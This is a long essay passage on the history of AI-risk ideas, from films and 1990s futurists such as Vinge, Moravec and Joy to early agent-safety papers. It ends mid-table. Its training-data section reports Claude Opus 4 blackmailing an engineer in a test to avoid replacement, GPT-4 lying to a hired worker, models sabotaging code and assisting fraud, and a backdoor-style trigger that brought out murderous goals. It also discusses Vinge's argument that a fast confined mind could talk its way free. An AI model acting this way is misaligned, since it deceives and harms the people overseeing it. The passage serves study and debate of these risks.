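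*The Matrix* may not have left people worried about AI. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction credits it with bringing major themes of written science fiction to a wide public, and records a burst of philosophy books that used it as a starting point, largely to discuss whether the world is real. Fran Drescher, the president of the American actors' union, was likewise worried about deception when she warned in 2024 that AI would "entrap us in a matrix where none of us know what's real". The Los Angeles Times article *The movies went soft on AI* quotes her speech and argues that later films such as *Her* and *Ex Machina* encourage the audience to sympathise with the machine, so AI is no longer such an easy villain.

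The case that films misled people starts with their plots, which need an enemy. The machines on screen therefore mostly have malice, or at least a will to survive, whereas the better-argued warnings since Wiener had been about machines that do what they are told, such as a bottle factory that makes too many bottles. Brookings makes this complaint with Skynet in mind, and argues that the more urgent risk is a system that pursues a badly specified goal at great speed. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, gave a similar warning in a 2018 report on AI narratives that it produced with Cave and Dihal's research centre. It said that stories full of humanoid robots, ending in either paradise or doom, could give people false expectations and draw public debate away from nearer problems.

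Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who had been trying since the late 1990s to interest people in the dangers of advanced AI, described the films' effect on conversation in a 2007 essay on generalising from fictional evidence. More than half the time, he wrote, people first responded to the subject by asking whether he meant something like the Terminator films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. His objection was partly statistical. Scriptwriters choose events because they make a good story, so a film is not a sample of what might happen and shouldn't raise or lower anyone's estimate of how likely those events are. In practice films do affect people's estimates, because people start from the film and adjust, even while they insist that it is only a film.

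People who work on AI risk often say that pictures of evil robots made the subject look silly. In the 2010s the physicist Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from technology, complained that he had lost count of the articles on AI risk illustrated with an evil-looking robot carrying a weapon. He joked that such articles neatly summarise the scenario that AI researchers don't worry about. The pictures may well have had this effect, but the evidence is mostly testimony from people in the field, and I. J. Good's warnings had led to little action well before *The Terminator* came out.

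Films can also distort how people retell real events. In 2024 the historian Yuval Noah Harari told American television audiences that GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, had failed a test meant to keep robots off websites, hired a human worker online to pass it, and lied to the worker about being visually impaired. Amanda Gefter, in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), calls this version "wildly misleading". The researchers running the experiment had suggested the hiring site and operated it for the model. The model did write the lie itself, which is still a concern, but the real event was much less like a film than Harari's account.

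Wiener's 1960 essay and Good's 1965 paper on the intelligence explosion came before all the films described here, so their arguments can't have come from the films. Where a plot resembles an earlier warning, as *WarGames* resembles Wiener's war game, the writers may have read the warning or thought of the idea themselves. The few documented links are two advisers on *2001*, one reading list, and a question a president asked his general.

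### Stories of hostile AI in training data

Since 2025 researchers have studied an effect of these films that nobody in the 1990s seems to have considered. During pretraining, a large language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing, including film scripts, plot summaries and arguments about the Terminator. Developers then train it to behave as a helpful assistant, a stage called post-training. If so much writing about AI shows it turning on its makers, a model that has to act as an AI might use those stories as a guide.

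The best-known statement of the idea is *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025) by TurnTrout, the online name of Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind. The worry covers blog posts and research papers about dangerous AI as much as fiction. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner calls the theory "pretty hypothetical" but thinks the mechanism is probably real. He has noticed that models' bad behaviour looks suspiciously like what people had predicted online. The predictions may have caused the behaviour, but they may also have been right, or researchers may find only what they look for.

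An example resembling HAL's story came two months after Turner's post. In a test before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic placed the model in a fictional company and gave it emails showing that it was about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In most runs, the model threatened to expose him. Fortune (2025) points out that the testers had left it only two real options, to accept replacement or to try blackmail. A year later, according to Euronews (2026), Anthropic wrote that it believed the original source of this behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

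The AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", a detailed scenario in which AI takes over, had already argued against this kind of explanation. Critics had told the group that publishing such scenarios might help bring them about. *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* replies that post-training matters far more than pretraining. Claude mostly behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be and not like the Terminator, whatever the balance of stories on the internet. The reply also discusses a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which a model trained on fake documents about Claude cheating at its tasks went on to cheat more, but even simple post-training on the model's behaviour removed most of the difference.

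Testing what pretraining does requires training models from scratch on different text. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) did this with four models of 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards. Each was trained on about 550 billion tokens, or word fragments. One model got ordinary web text. For another, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI, including evil AI characters such as HAL. The other two got the unfiltered text plus millions of synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems in high-stakes situations behaved badly for one model and well for the other. The researchers then gave every model thousands of questions with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding a shutdown. The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action.

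| Training text | Questions that matched the synthetic documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most AI material removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Removing the AI material clearly helped, but the filter took out news and research along with the fiction, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from removing stories about machines like HAL. The added documents also mixed research papers and news articles with science fiction and film plots.

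The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker than the evidence that good ones help. Extra documents about badly behaved AI raised the rate of misaligned choices by six percentage points on the matching questions and not at all on the others. After post-training, the model trained on those documents chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model. The benefit of the good examples lasted. With a prompt that asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on them chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues could do only one training run of each kind, and choosing a multiple-choice answer is very different from committing blackmail.

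OpenAI then tried the same documents on a larger model, about the size of its o4-mini. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, by Korbak and colleagues, compares three versions of the model: one trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, one on as many about badly behaved AI, and one on neither. All three then went through training in reasoning, with no safety training. On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three came out in the expected order, though closer together. In more realistic conversations, the good and bad documents had much the same effect, and both versions did at least as well as the one with no extra documents. When the models acted as agents, their results did not differ significantly on average. On one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on the bad examples did better than the one trained on the good.

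Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, in *Teaching Claude Why*, think the blackmail happened mainly because Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. They think that when Claude was given an unfamiliar task, it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and drew on what it had learned about AI characters in pretraining. In a related test, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers then trained models on fictional stories in which an AI behaves admirably, none of them specifically about blackmail. Training on a large set of documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude, with an emphasis on such stories, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In separate runs, the gains from this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

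That shows that good stories can help, but not that bad stories caused the problem. Kutasov and colleagues say the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction, but they never trained a model without it. They also reduced misaligned behaviour to around 1% without using any stories about AI, by training on about 3 million tokens of conversations in which users asked for advice on ethical dilemmas. So the company's public statement goes beyond what the experiments showed, and some commentators have gone further still. Finn (2026), in *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, writes that when Claude falls back on its training data "it acts like the AIs in the stories it has read about", and lists the machines of *Terminator*, *2001* and *The Matrix*.

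It isn't clear why OpenAI and Anthropic got such different results. OpenAI suggests that 340 million tokens may have been too few, but Anthropic saw a significant improvement from 14 million tokens of stories. Judging by the test with other names, a more likely reason is that many of Anthropic's documents were about Claude, while OpenAI's were about AI systems in general. Anthropic's models also had safety training to build on. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reviews the studies so far and calls the evidence on robustness mixed, because some effects persist through later training and others disappear.

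The most direct evidence that a film can affect a model comes from an experiment summarised in Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026). Researchers trained a model on benevolent goals that matched those of the good Terminator in *Terminator 2*. When they told the model that the year was 1984, it adopted the murderous goals of the Terminator in the first film, which is set in that year. The researchers had trained it only on the good goals, so the murderous ones must have come from what the model had already learned about the films. The effect took special training to produce, so it doesn't show that an ordinary assistant has hidden murderous goals.

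There is some evidence that AI assistants tend to take after characters who behave like them. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes models trained on 6,000 stories about people, some helpful and some dismissive, with each type given its own quirk, such as a habit of talking about bees or about crows. The assistants mostly picked up the helpful characters' quirks, but a system prompt that made the assistant dismissive shifted it towards the dismissive characters' quirks. If the same is true of stories about machines, a helpful assistant should pick up little from Skynet. It may pick up more from HAL, which is polite, capable and eager to help for the first half of *2001*.

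Models may also distinguish today's chatbots from the superintelligences of fiction. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) points out that nearly all the real chatbots described in training text behave well, while discussion of superintelligence is much less favourable. A model that came to regard itself as a superintelligence might therefore draw on worse examples.

Anthropic reported that its later models never blackmailed anyone in these tests. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, July 2026) described four further failures in leading models from several developers: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling data and coaching whistleblowers. Many films show computers committing sabotage, but it is harder to think of one in which a computer mislabels data.

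## What did Vinge and other futurists of the 1990s predict?

Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a NASA symposium in March 1993. He meant the paper as a forecast. Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He had already written about the idea in a 1983 column in *Omni* magazine, which *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, a list of his own essays, describes as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity".

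The word "singularity" came from the mathematician John von Neumann. According to his colleague Stanislaw Ulam, von Neumann had talked about technology approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". He seems to have meant ordinary progress getting faster and faster. Vinge thought the essential point was the arrival of something more intelligent than people, because people could not predict what it would do. He thought this could happen in four ways. A computer might become superhumanly intelligent, or a large network might "wake up" together with its users. People might connect themselves so closely to computers that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain.

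### From faster hardware to a runaway

Vinge's argument starts with hardware, which had been improving steadily for decades. He relied on the work of Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who had tried to compare brains with computers. In an essay from the early 1990s, *The Universal Robot*, Moravec estimated that a computer would need about a billion calculations a second to detect edges and motion as well as the human retina does. He multiplied this by ten thousand to get a figure for the whole brain, ten trillion calculations a second.

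In August 1992 the computer company Thinking Machines held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. Vinge reports that most participants agreed with Moravec that computers would match the brain's power in ten to forty years. Some thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Others suspected that a single neuron does far more computing than people generally believed, in which case computers might be short by a factor of ten billion. Moravec estimated that machines improved a thousandfold every twenty years. At that rate, computers would close a thousandfold gap by about 2012 and a ten-billionfold gap by about 2060.

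Supercomputers passed ten trillion calculations a second in the early 2000s, near the start of the workshop's range, and no thinking machine appeared. Vinge had allowed for such a delay. He expected many false starts in developing the software, so he thought self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become much more powerful than the brain.

Vinge expected this to lead to Good's intelligence explosion, with each round of improvement taking less time than the one before. He drew an analogy with evolution. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection allows, because they can test a new design only by living with it. People can imagine what an idea would lead to and reject it without trying it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that a machine that ran such simulations faster still would be as far beyond people as people are beyond animals.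 He thought Good had not faced the consequences, because such a machine would not be humanity's tool any more than people are the tools of rabbits.

The analogy makes a runaway easier to imagine, but it doesn't show how fast one would happen. Vinge wrote of "a month or two (or a day or two)" between the machine's arrival and a world beyond human understanding. The argument doesn't rule out fifty years, and several of his critics later attacked this point.

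He also thought that nobody could prevent it, because every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, and a country that forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first. In 1966, Cade had said much the same about governments. The argument works best when a single cheat can defeat a ban and cheating is easy to hide. It is weaker if the work needs rare and conspicuous equipment, since governments could then watch who has it.

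### Drexler's sealed laboratory and Vinge's prisoner

If people can't prevent such a machine, they might still be able to confine it. The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested this in *Engines of Creation* (1986), the book that popularized nanotechnology. He agreed that superhuman machines were coming and would be dangerous, but argued that people could surround them with rules or physical barriers, then safely examine and use their results.

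Drexler proposed a similar arrangement for assemblers, tiny machines that would build things atom by atom and might copy themselves out of control. Researchers would work with assemblers sealed in a laboratory that let information through but not matter. The Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* explains that this could be secure because a wall a centimetre thick is to a device a thousandth of a millimetre across what a wall kilometres thick is to a person. A spark of static electricity would be enough to destroy the device.

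Vinge thought people could not keep a much faster mind confined. He asked his readers to imagine being shut in a house, with little access to the outside world, by masters who thought a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner would be about half a minute for the masters. Given years to think, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom.

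Drexler's wall offers no protection here, because advice is information and the laboratory is designed to let information out. His other safeguard, examining the results, is harder to dismiss, because checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. People can check a faster machine's mathematical proof line by line, and they can test a new alloy before building a bridge with it. They can't check advice on whom to trust or which war to avoid in these ways, so the safety of Drexler's plan depends heavily on what people ask the machine for.

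Vinge also never argued that the machine would want to get out. Readers who imagine themselves locked in a house supply that motive from their own dislike of captivity. A machine might try to escape to pursue its own aims, or because escaping would help with a task someone had given it, but Vinge didn't say which he had in mind.

He said less about building rules into the machine, as in Asimov's Three Laws. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make it clearly less capable than unrestricted machines, and that competition would then favour the more dangerous models. This is true of a rule that forbids the quickest way to do a job, but less true of misstated goals, because a machine with the wrong goal is worse at its job as well as less safe, which gives its maker commercial reasons to fix it.

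Vinge still found Asimov's dream attractive. He pictured a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's abilities, which could satisfy "your every safe wish (whatever that means)". The bracketed words are about as close as the paper comes to the alignment problem, and Vinge did not pursue the idea.

Vinge feared another outcome more than extinction. He thought a world run by superhuman machines would still have plenty of work for minds of roughly human ability, as components of larger systems. Some of these minds might be very like people, but with a single-minded dedication that would put a person in a mental hospital.

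### Amplified people, and Vinge's dates

The other way to reach the Singularity was to make people more intelligent, which Vinge called intelligence amplification. He thought this would probably be easier than building a mind from scratch, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He wrote that in 1993 someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. He suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, and Garry Kasparov played such a match in Spain in 1998. Vinge also wanted research on direct links to the brain, and thought even a link carrying 100 bits a second would greatly help people paralysed by a stroke.

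Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be clearly safer, but admitted that he could not show it was. He wrote that a few amplified people could become a sinister elite, and that humans had evolved to see competition as deadly, whereas a creature designed from scratch might be much kinder. This argument was unusual for the 1990s because it treated a machine's motives as dependent on how people make it, though Vinge did not say how to make a kind one.

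The writer Charles Platt had told Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. So Vinge gave specific years, and said he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030. The later date is seven years after 2023, when the "thirty years" of his opening ended.

As of late 2026, the later date is still four years away. No machine yet surpasses people at all intellectual work, as Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine requires. But AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they do a growing share of the work of building their successors, under human supervision. This progress has taken years, not days, which is consistent with Vinge's prediction because his runaway starts only when machines have overtaken people.

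Vinge later became more careful. In *Hardware Trends and Software Futures*, a talk to computer professionals, Vinge (2005) warned against betting on any single vision of the future. He presented the Singularity as one of four scenarios and called it the most likely "of the non-disasters". He also distinguished a hard takeoff, lasting days or even hours, from a soft one lasting years, which might leave time to plan and to establish good relations with the new minds.

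### Moravec, Minsky and Kurzweil on machines as successors

Moravec expected machines to replace people and was glad of it. In his book *Mind Children* (1988) he described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring. In *The Universal Robot* he set out a timetable based loosely on the evolution of animals:

| Period | What robots would be able to do | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | Follow fixed programs for many jobs in factories and homes | Reptile |
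| 2010–2020 | Learn from success and failure | Small mammal |
| 2020–2030 | Rehearse a task in simulation before doing it | Monkey |
| 2030–2040 | Reason about the world around them | Human |
| After 2050 | Replace people in every essential task | None |

Moravec predicted these stages because he had noticed that tasks people find hard are often easy for machines, and vice versa. He estimated that an average computer was a million times better than a person at arithmetic and a million times worse at seeing and moving. Seeing and moving have evolved over hundreds of millions of years, but abstract reasoning over perhaps less than a hundred thousand. He therefore expected useful robots to need animal skills first and to acquire reasoning later. As it turned out, AI systems could discuss law and mathematics well before any robot could be trusted to cook dinner in an unfamiliar kitchen.

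Moravec's example for the second stage was cooking. A robot making beef Stroganoff keeps banging its elbow on a cupboard. Its program has several options for each step, each with a number for how desirable it is. After a collision, a "pain" system lowers the numbers of recently used options. A "pleasure" system raises them when a job goes well or the batteries are full. After enough bangs, the robot chops with its other hand. The owner could also train it by saying "good" and "bad".

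This is an early popular account of learning from a reward function, a rule that scores a program's actions. Moravec expected the process to give each robot a distinct character. He didn't ask what would happen if a robot found a way to get its pleasure signal without doing the cooking.

Moravec was vague about robots' motives. At the start of the essay he predicts that robots will make more and more of their own decisions and slowly develop "a volition and purposes of their own". By the end he describes them as children who share our goals and grow up shaped by our values. Robots could have both their own purposes and our values, as human children do, but human children inherit much more from their parents than lessons. Moravec gave no reason why a machine would keep its makers' values when nothing forced it to. He pictured a peaceful separation, with the machines expanding into space and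 people living on an Earth that the machines subsidised. In *Robot* (1998) he added that people would tax the companies that robots ran, live on the proceeds, and pass laws to keep those companies well behaved.

Marvin Minsky rejected the idea that humans and machines were two opposing sides. His *Scientific American* article *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (Minsky, 1994) began with the limits of the human body. Even with good medicine, people rarely live much past 115. They also learn very slowly. The psychologist Thomas Landauer had reviewed experiments on memory and found that nobody could take in more than about two bits a second for long. Someone who kept that up for twelve hours a day for a hundred years would learn about three billion bits, less than a compact disc holds.

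Minsky's remedy was to replace worn-out parts, including parts of the brain, with machinery that nanotechnology would make possible. He argued that copying a brain would not require every detail, because each part depends only on the important effects of the others. Eventually people would replace everything and become machines themselves, so he saw little sense in thinking of "us" and "them". He borrowed Moravec's phrase "mind-children" for these descendants. They might think a million times faster than people do, the same figure Vinge had used for his prisoner, and Minsky found the prospect attractive.

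The argument depends on gradual change, because a person who replaces one part of the brain at a time could presumably notice if the result no longer cared about the same things. A company that builds a new mind from scratch has no such continuity. In the 1994 article, Minsky makes little use of his 1984 warning about careless design.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil put dates on the gradual version in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He predicted that a thousand-dollar computer would match the brain's computing power by about 2019, that machines would claim to be conscious by 2029, and that there would be no clear distinction between people and computers by 2099. If he is right, the alignment problem mostly disappears for anyone who merges with a machine, because the machine's goals are then the person's own. It remains for everyone else, who would have to live with neighbours whose intelligence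 had been amplified, as Vinge had pointed out.

### Warwick, de Garis and Joy on conflict

Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, expected machines to take control from humans. In *March of the Machines* (1997) he argued that humans dominate the Earth because they are the most intelligent things on it, that machines could soon be more intelligent, and that machines would then dominate. He imagined machines in charge in 2050. In 1998 he had a surgeon put a small transmitter in his arm, and he later argued that people should upgrade themselves to keep up with machines.

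Warwick's argument is weakest in its last step. Human beings evolved to compete for food, territory and mates, and they used their intelligence for those purposes. A machine cleverer than people has the means to dominate them, but whether it would try depends on its purpose, which Warwick largely left out.

Hugo de Garis, who was building artificial brains in Japan in the 1990s, predicted that people would go to war with each other over whether to build superintelligent machines, which he called "artilects", short for "artificial intellects". In *The Artilect War*, a 2005 book that developed his warnings from the 1990s, he claimed that artilects could be trillions of trillions of trillions of times more intelligent than people. One side would see building them as humanity's purpose, and the other would fight to prevent it. He thought that billions of people could die.

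Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, gave the warning that reached the most people. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an article for *Wired*, Joy (2000) dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar at a conference. Kurzweil gave him an advance copy of part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which included a passage about a world in which machines do everything better than people. Joy found its reasoning persuasive, then discovered that the passage's author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose letter bombs had killed three people. The passage came from the manifesto that American newspapers had printed in 1995.

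Kaczynski thought people would let machines make more and more decisions because the machines made better ones. The machines wouldn't seize power, and people wouldn't deliberately hand it over, but eventually society would be so complicated that only machines could run it, and switching them off would amount to suicide. If people did keep control, he thought it would belong to a tiny elite that no longer needed everyone else. The first scenario doesn't require machines to have aims of their own, and it is very close to Butler's letter of 1863, in which people also lose control through a series of sensible choices.

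Joy was at least as worried about genetic engineering and nanotechnology as about robots. He feared that the products of all three might copy themselves, so one mistake or one malicious person could do unlimited harm. He proposed "relinquishment", meaning giving up research that was too dangerous, with inspections to enforce it. His precedent was the American decision in 1969 to give up biological weapons.

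The precedent supports Vinge as well as Joy. The United States did stop developing biological weapons, and an international ban followed in 1972, but the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built an enormous programme. A ban on intelligent machines would be harder still, because capable computers are useful to everyone, while biological weapons are of little use in peacetime.

### Objections from philosophers, programmers and economists

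People used two well-known arguments to claim that there would be no thinking machines to worry about. In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle imagined a man locked in a room with a rulebook for handling Chinese symbols. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to produce answers that a native speaker would accept, though he understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program, however good, is not enough for understanding.

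In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), the British mathematician Roger Penrose used Gödel's theorem to argue that no computer could reproduce human insight. According to the theorem, any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Penrose argued that a mathematician can see that certain of these statements are true, so human insight can't come from following such rules. The usual reply is that a mathematician can see this only by knowing that the rules are consistent, and nobody knows this about the rules their own brain might be following.

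Vinge called both arguments widely respected and granted that, if either was right, the Singularity might never happen. He conceded too much to Searle. The man in Searle's room gives good answers without understanding them, and a machine could win wars or design other machines in the same way. It would be as dangerous as one that understood. Good had made this point about the homing missile. Penrose's argument is more relevant, because it limits what a computer can do, but a machine could do great harm without having every human insight. Minsky dismissed all these arguments. He thought that philosophers who denied machines a mind had assumed a magical ingredient with no detectable properties.

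The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, wrote "One Half of a Manifesto" in 2000 against what he called cybernetic totalism. He granted that hardware was improving rapidly but argued that software was not. In his view, large programs remained brittle and full of faults, and faster computers mostly let programmers write bigger and clumsier ones. He also made the moral objection that people who talk about what machines will inevitably do avoid responsibility for what they themselves are doing.

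Vinge took the point about software seriously, and in a 2005 talk he turned it into a joke law. "Murphy's counterpoint to Moore's Law" states that the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware. If computers become a thousand times faster every twenty years, software improves by the same fixed amount in each period, and there is no runaway. This may well describe programs that people write line by line. Today's leading AI systems avoided this limit because engineers train them on huge amounts of data instead of writing out their behaviour as rules, so faster hardware has improved them much more directly.

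In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited about a dozen people to comment on Vinge's idea. Most of them accepted that machines would one day be more intelligent than people, but they disputed the speed. Hanson's own objection was about the arithmetic of self-improvement. Suppose an engineer takes a week to become 1% more productive. If each further 1% is no harder, each step takes slightly less time than the one before, and the engineer becomes infinitely productive after only 101 weeks. But if each step is also 1% harder than the last, every step takes exactly a week and growth continues at a steady 1% a week. If the difficulty rises any faster, progress slows down.

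Hanson expected improvements to get harder, since people make the easiest ones first. He pointed out that computers had made engineers far more productive over several decades, yet chips had kept improving at the same rate because they had become harder to design. This is decent evidence about tools that help human engineers, but it less clearly applies to machines that replace them, since a company can make as many copies of those machines as it can afford.

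Max More, a philosopher who otherwise welcomed advanced technology, thought that even a superintelligence would have to wait for experiments to finish, raise money and persuade slower people and companies to cooperate. He therefore expected a surge in progress but no singularity. The AI researcher Alexander Chislenko doubted that speed alone was worth much. He argued that if engineers could model the mind of an insect, a million times more computing power would let them run many such minds very fast, but would not make those minds smarter.

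The physicist Michael Nielsen questioned whether intelligence leads to dominance. He noted that Richard Feynman never ran for president. He suggested that very intelligent machines might have no interest in the things people care about controlling, and might occupy their own niche. This is a fair reply to Warwick, but it depends on machines happening to lack such interests, and even a machine with no wish to rule could take resources that people need.

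### What should the machines want?

Nearly all of these writers asked whether and when machines would replace people, but they seldom asked how anyone could specify the machines' goals. Warwick had little reason to ask, because he thought greater intelligence would lead to dominance whatever the machine's purpose. Moravec assumed that the machines would pick up human values while growing up among people, and Kurzweil assumed that the users would be part of the machine. Vinge thought the machines lay behind "an opaque wall across the future", beyond what people could foresee.

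In his contribution to Hanson's discussion, Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher then in his twenties, disputed the claim that people could know nothing about the world after the Singularity. If that were true, he argued, they would have no reason to try to make the Singularity go well, since they couldn't tell what their actions would lead to. He thought they could know quite a lot. People would build the first superintelligence and could presumably influence its values, and a machine that powerful would rearrange the world to suit those values. Anyone who wanted to predict the future should therefore find out what the builders of the superintelligence would value.

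Bostrom also rejected the idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine would revolt and choose a worthier goal. He thought it would have no reason to change its most basic values, and that those values could be anything. A superintelligence could even have the sole purpose of turning the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible, though he found it hard to imagine why anyone would choose to build such a machine.

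He did mention that a machine might end up with values its makers never intended, but he thought this would require a serious mistake, and he didn't discuss how they might avoid it. Wiener had thought such mistakes were easy to make, as in his example of the bottle factory. Another contributor, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was then so eager for the Singularity that he put it ahead of humanity's survival.

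## How did the first technical papers try to stop an agent from doing harm?

In the 1990s, a few computer scientists asked how to specify a machine's goals, though for much simpler machines than the ones Vinge had in mind. They wanted to know how to build a program that follows orders without doing damage along the way. They started from Asimov's laws of robotics, which many engineers knew from his stories.

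### Clarke's test of Asimov's laws

In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (1993), a two-part article for the magazine *IEEE Computer*, the Australian information systems specialist Roger Clarke examined the laws as if they were an engineering design. He treated Asimov's stories as thought experiments about the design and classified the ways it fails.

Some failures come from the wording of an order or a law. In one story, a person orders a robot to pull a bar towards itself "firmly". The robot is much stronger than a human, so it bends the bar and ruins a control mechanism. The term "human being" is a more serious problem, because whoever programs the robot's definition of a human decides whom the First Law protects.

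The laws also leave much to a robot's judgment. Nearly everything a robot does puts somebody at slight risk, so a robot that took the First Law literally could do almost nothing. In Asimov's first robot story, a robot snatches a girl out of the path of a tractor and knocks the breath out of her, which is plainly the right choice. But the laws don't specify how to weigh a likely small injury to one person against an unlikely serious injury to another. A robot may also do harm without knowing it. In another story, one robot adds a chemical to a glass of milk and a second robot serves it, poisoning someone.

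Clarke found further problems in keeping the laws in force. A burglar could disable a robot guard by ordering it to wait. Manufacturers would have to ensure that every robot contained the complete laws, since leaving out even part of one is dangerous. Asimov had imagined robots without the clause about harm through inaction. Such a robot could drop a heavy weight above a person, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and the remaining laws would then allow it to let the weight fall. Clarke also expected a machine's values to be hard to change later, because their effects would be spread across the system rather than confined to one replaceable part.

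Clarke then tried to write down the extra laws that Asimov's stories take for granted, which expanded the list from three laws to seven. One new law forbids a robot to act unless the laws govern its actions, and another forbids it to help build a robot that is exempt from them. Each addition brought more words to interpret and more ways for laws to conflict. Clarke concluded that no set of rules could reliably constrain robots.

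Asimov's stories show that his laws are too vague to program, but not that narrower rules must fail. He needed the laws to go wrong for his plots. Engineers rely on narrow rules all the time, such as the one that stops a lift from moving while its doors are open.

### Weld and Etzioni's two constraints

Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington tried the narrower kind of rule, apparently without knowing Clarke's article. Their interest was partly practical, because Etzioni was building softbots, programs that carry out a user's requests inside a computer system. *The First Law of Robotics*, their conference paper subtitled "a call to arms" (Weld and Etzioni, 1994), described two obedient agents that cause trouble. A construction robot fills a pothole as ordered but leaves its steamroller, spilled oil and lumps of tar in the traffic. A softbot told to bring disk use below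 90% deletes irreplaceable documents that have no backup. In both cases the agent achieves the goal its owner gave it, so the goal was misstated.

These agents plan by searching for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. A planning program, or planner, starts with a description of the world, a goal, and a list of possible actions with the conditions each one needs and the effects it has. Suppose the goal is to print a compressed file. Printing needs an uncompressed file, so the planner makes that a subgoal and puts an "uncompress" action first. It continues until the conditions for every action are met. The planner ignores anything the goal leaves out. If the goal is to free disk space, and deleting a thesis would free as much as deleting some old log files, it could choose either.

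Weld and Etzioni considered giving the agent a utility function, which would score every possible state of the world and rate losing a thesis as very bad. They decided against it because the agent would then need the best plan, and in the worst case it would have to examine every plan. They also rejected making the agent prove that each action was harmless, which would take far too much computing. Their agent instead accepts any plan that reaches the goal and satisfies two kinds of constraint.

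The stricter kind is dont-disturb(C), where C is a statement such as "file f is private". Every instance of C that was true at the start must still be true after every action:

$$\text{if } W_0 \models C\theta \text{ then } W_j \models C\theta, \text{ for every step } j \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } n$$

Here $W_0$ describes the world at the start, and $W_j$ describes it after the $j$th of the plan's $n$ actions. $\theta$ is a choice of particular names for the variables, such as a certain file for f, and $\models$ means that the statement is true in that description of the world.

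The constraint doesn't require the agent to make C true, so if a file was already public when the user gave the order, the agent can leave it public. An agent that does nothing therefore satisfies every constraint of this kind, which means no two of them can contradict each other. If one constraint protects open doors and another protects closed doors, the agent must leave every door as it found it.

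The weaker kind, restore(C), allows the agent to make C false for a while, as long as it cleans up afterwards. Each instance of C that was true at the start must be true again at the end, unless the goal itself, written $G$, rules it out:

$$\text{if } W_0 \models C\theta \text{ then } (W_n \models C\theta \text{ or } G \models \neg C\theta)$$

The symbol $\neg$ means "not". A softbot with the constraint restore(compressed(f)) may uncompress old mail files to search them, but should compress them again afterwards. If the user ordered it to uncompress a particular file, it leaves that file uncompressed.

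Weld and Etzioni ranked these demands strictly, with safety first, then the user's goal, then tidiness. The agent must refuse an order that it can't carry out safely, but it should obey an order even if it has to leave a mess. A strict ranking avoids the kind of deadlock that traps the robot in Asimov's "Runaround". But it also prevents the agent from making trade-offs, so the agent will refuse an extremely important order to avoid a trivial breach of a dont-disturb constraint.

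### How the softbot handles paper.tex

In Weld and Etzioni's main example, the user has protected documents with this constraint, in which ∨ means "or":

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

It means that anything that is now a file must either remain one or have a copy on backup tape. The user then tells the softbot to bring disk use below 90%, and the planner works as follows:

1. It looks for an action that frees space and finds the command that deletes paper.tex, a document with no backup.
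2. Before adding the command to the plan, it compares each effect of the command with each constraint. After the deletion, paper.tex would no longer be a file, so the constraint would hold only if the document were on tape.
3. The document isn't on tape. The deletion would therefore break the constraint, and the planner has to try one of four repairs.

| Repair | How it works | Can the planner use it for paper.tex? |
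|---|---|---|
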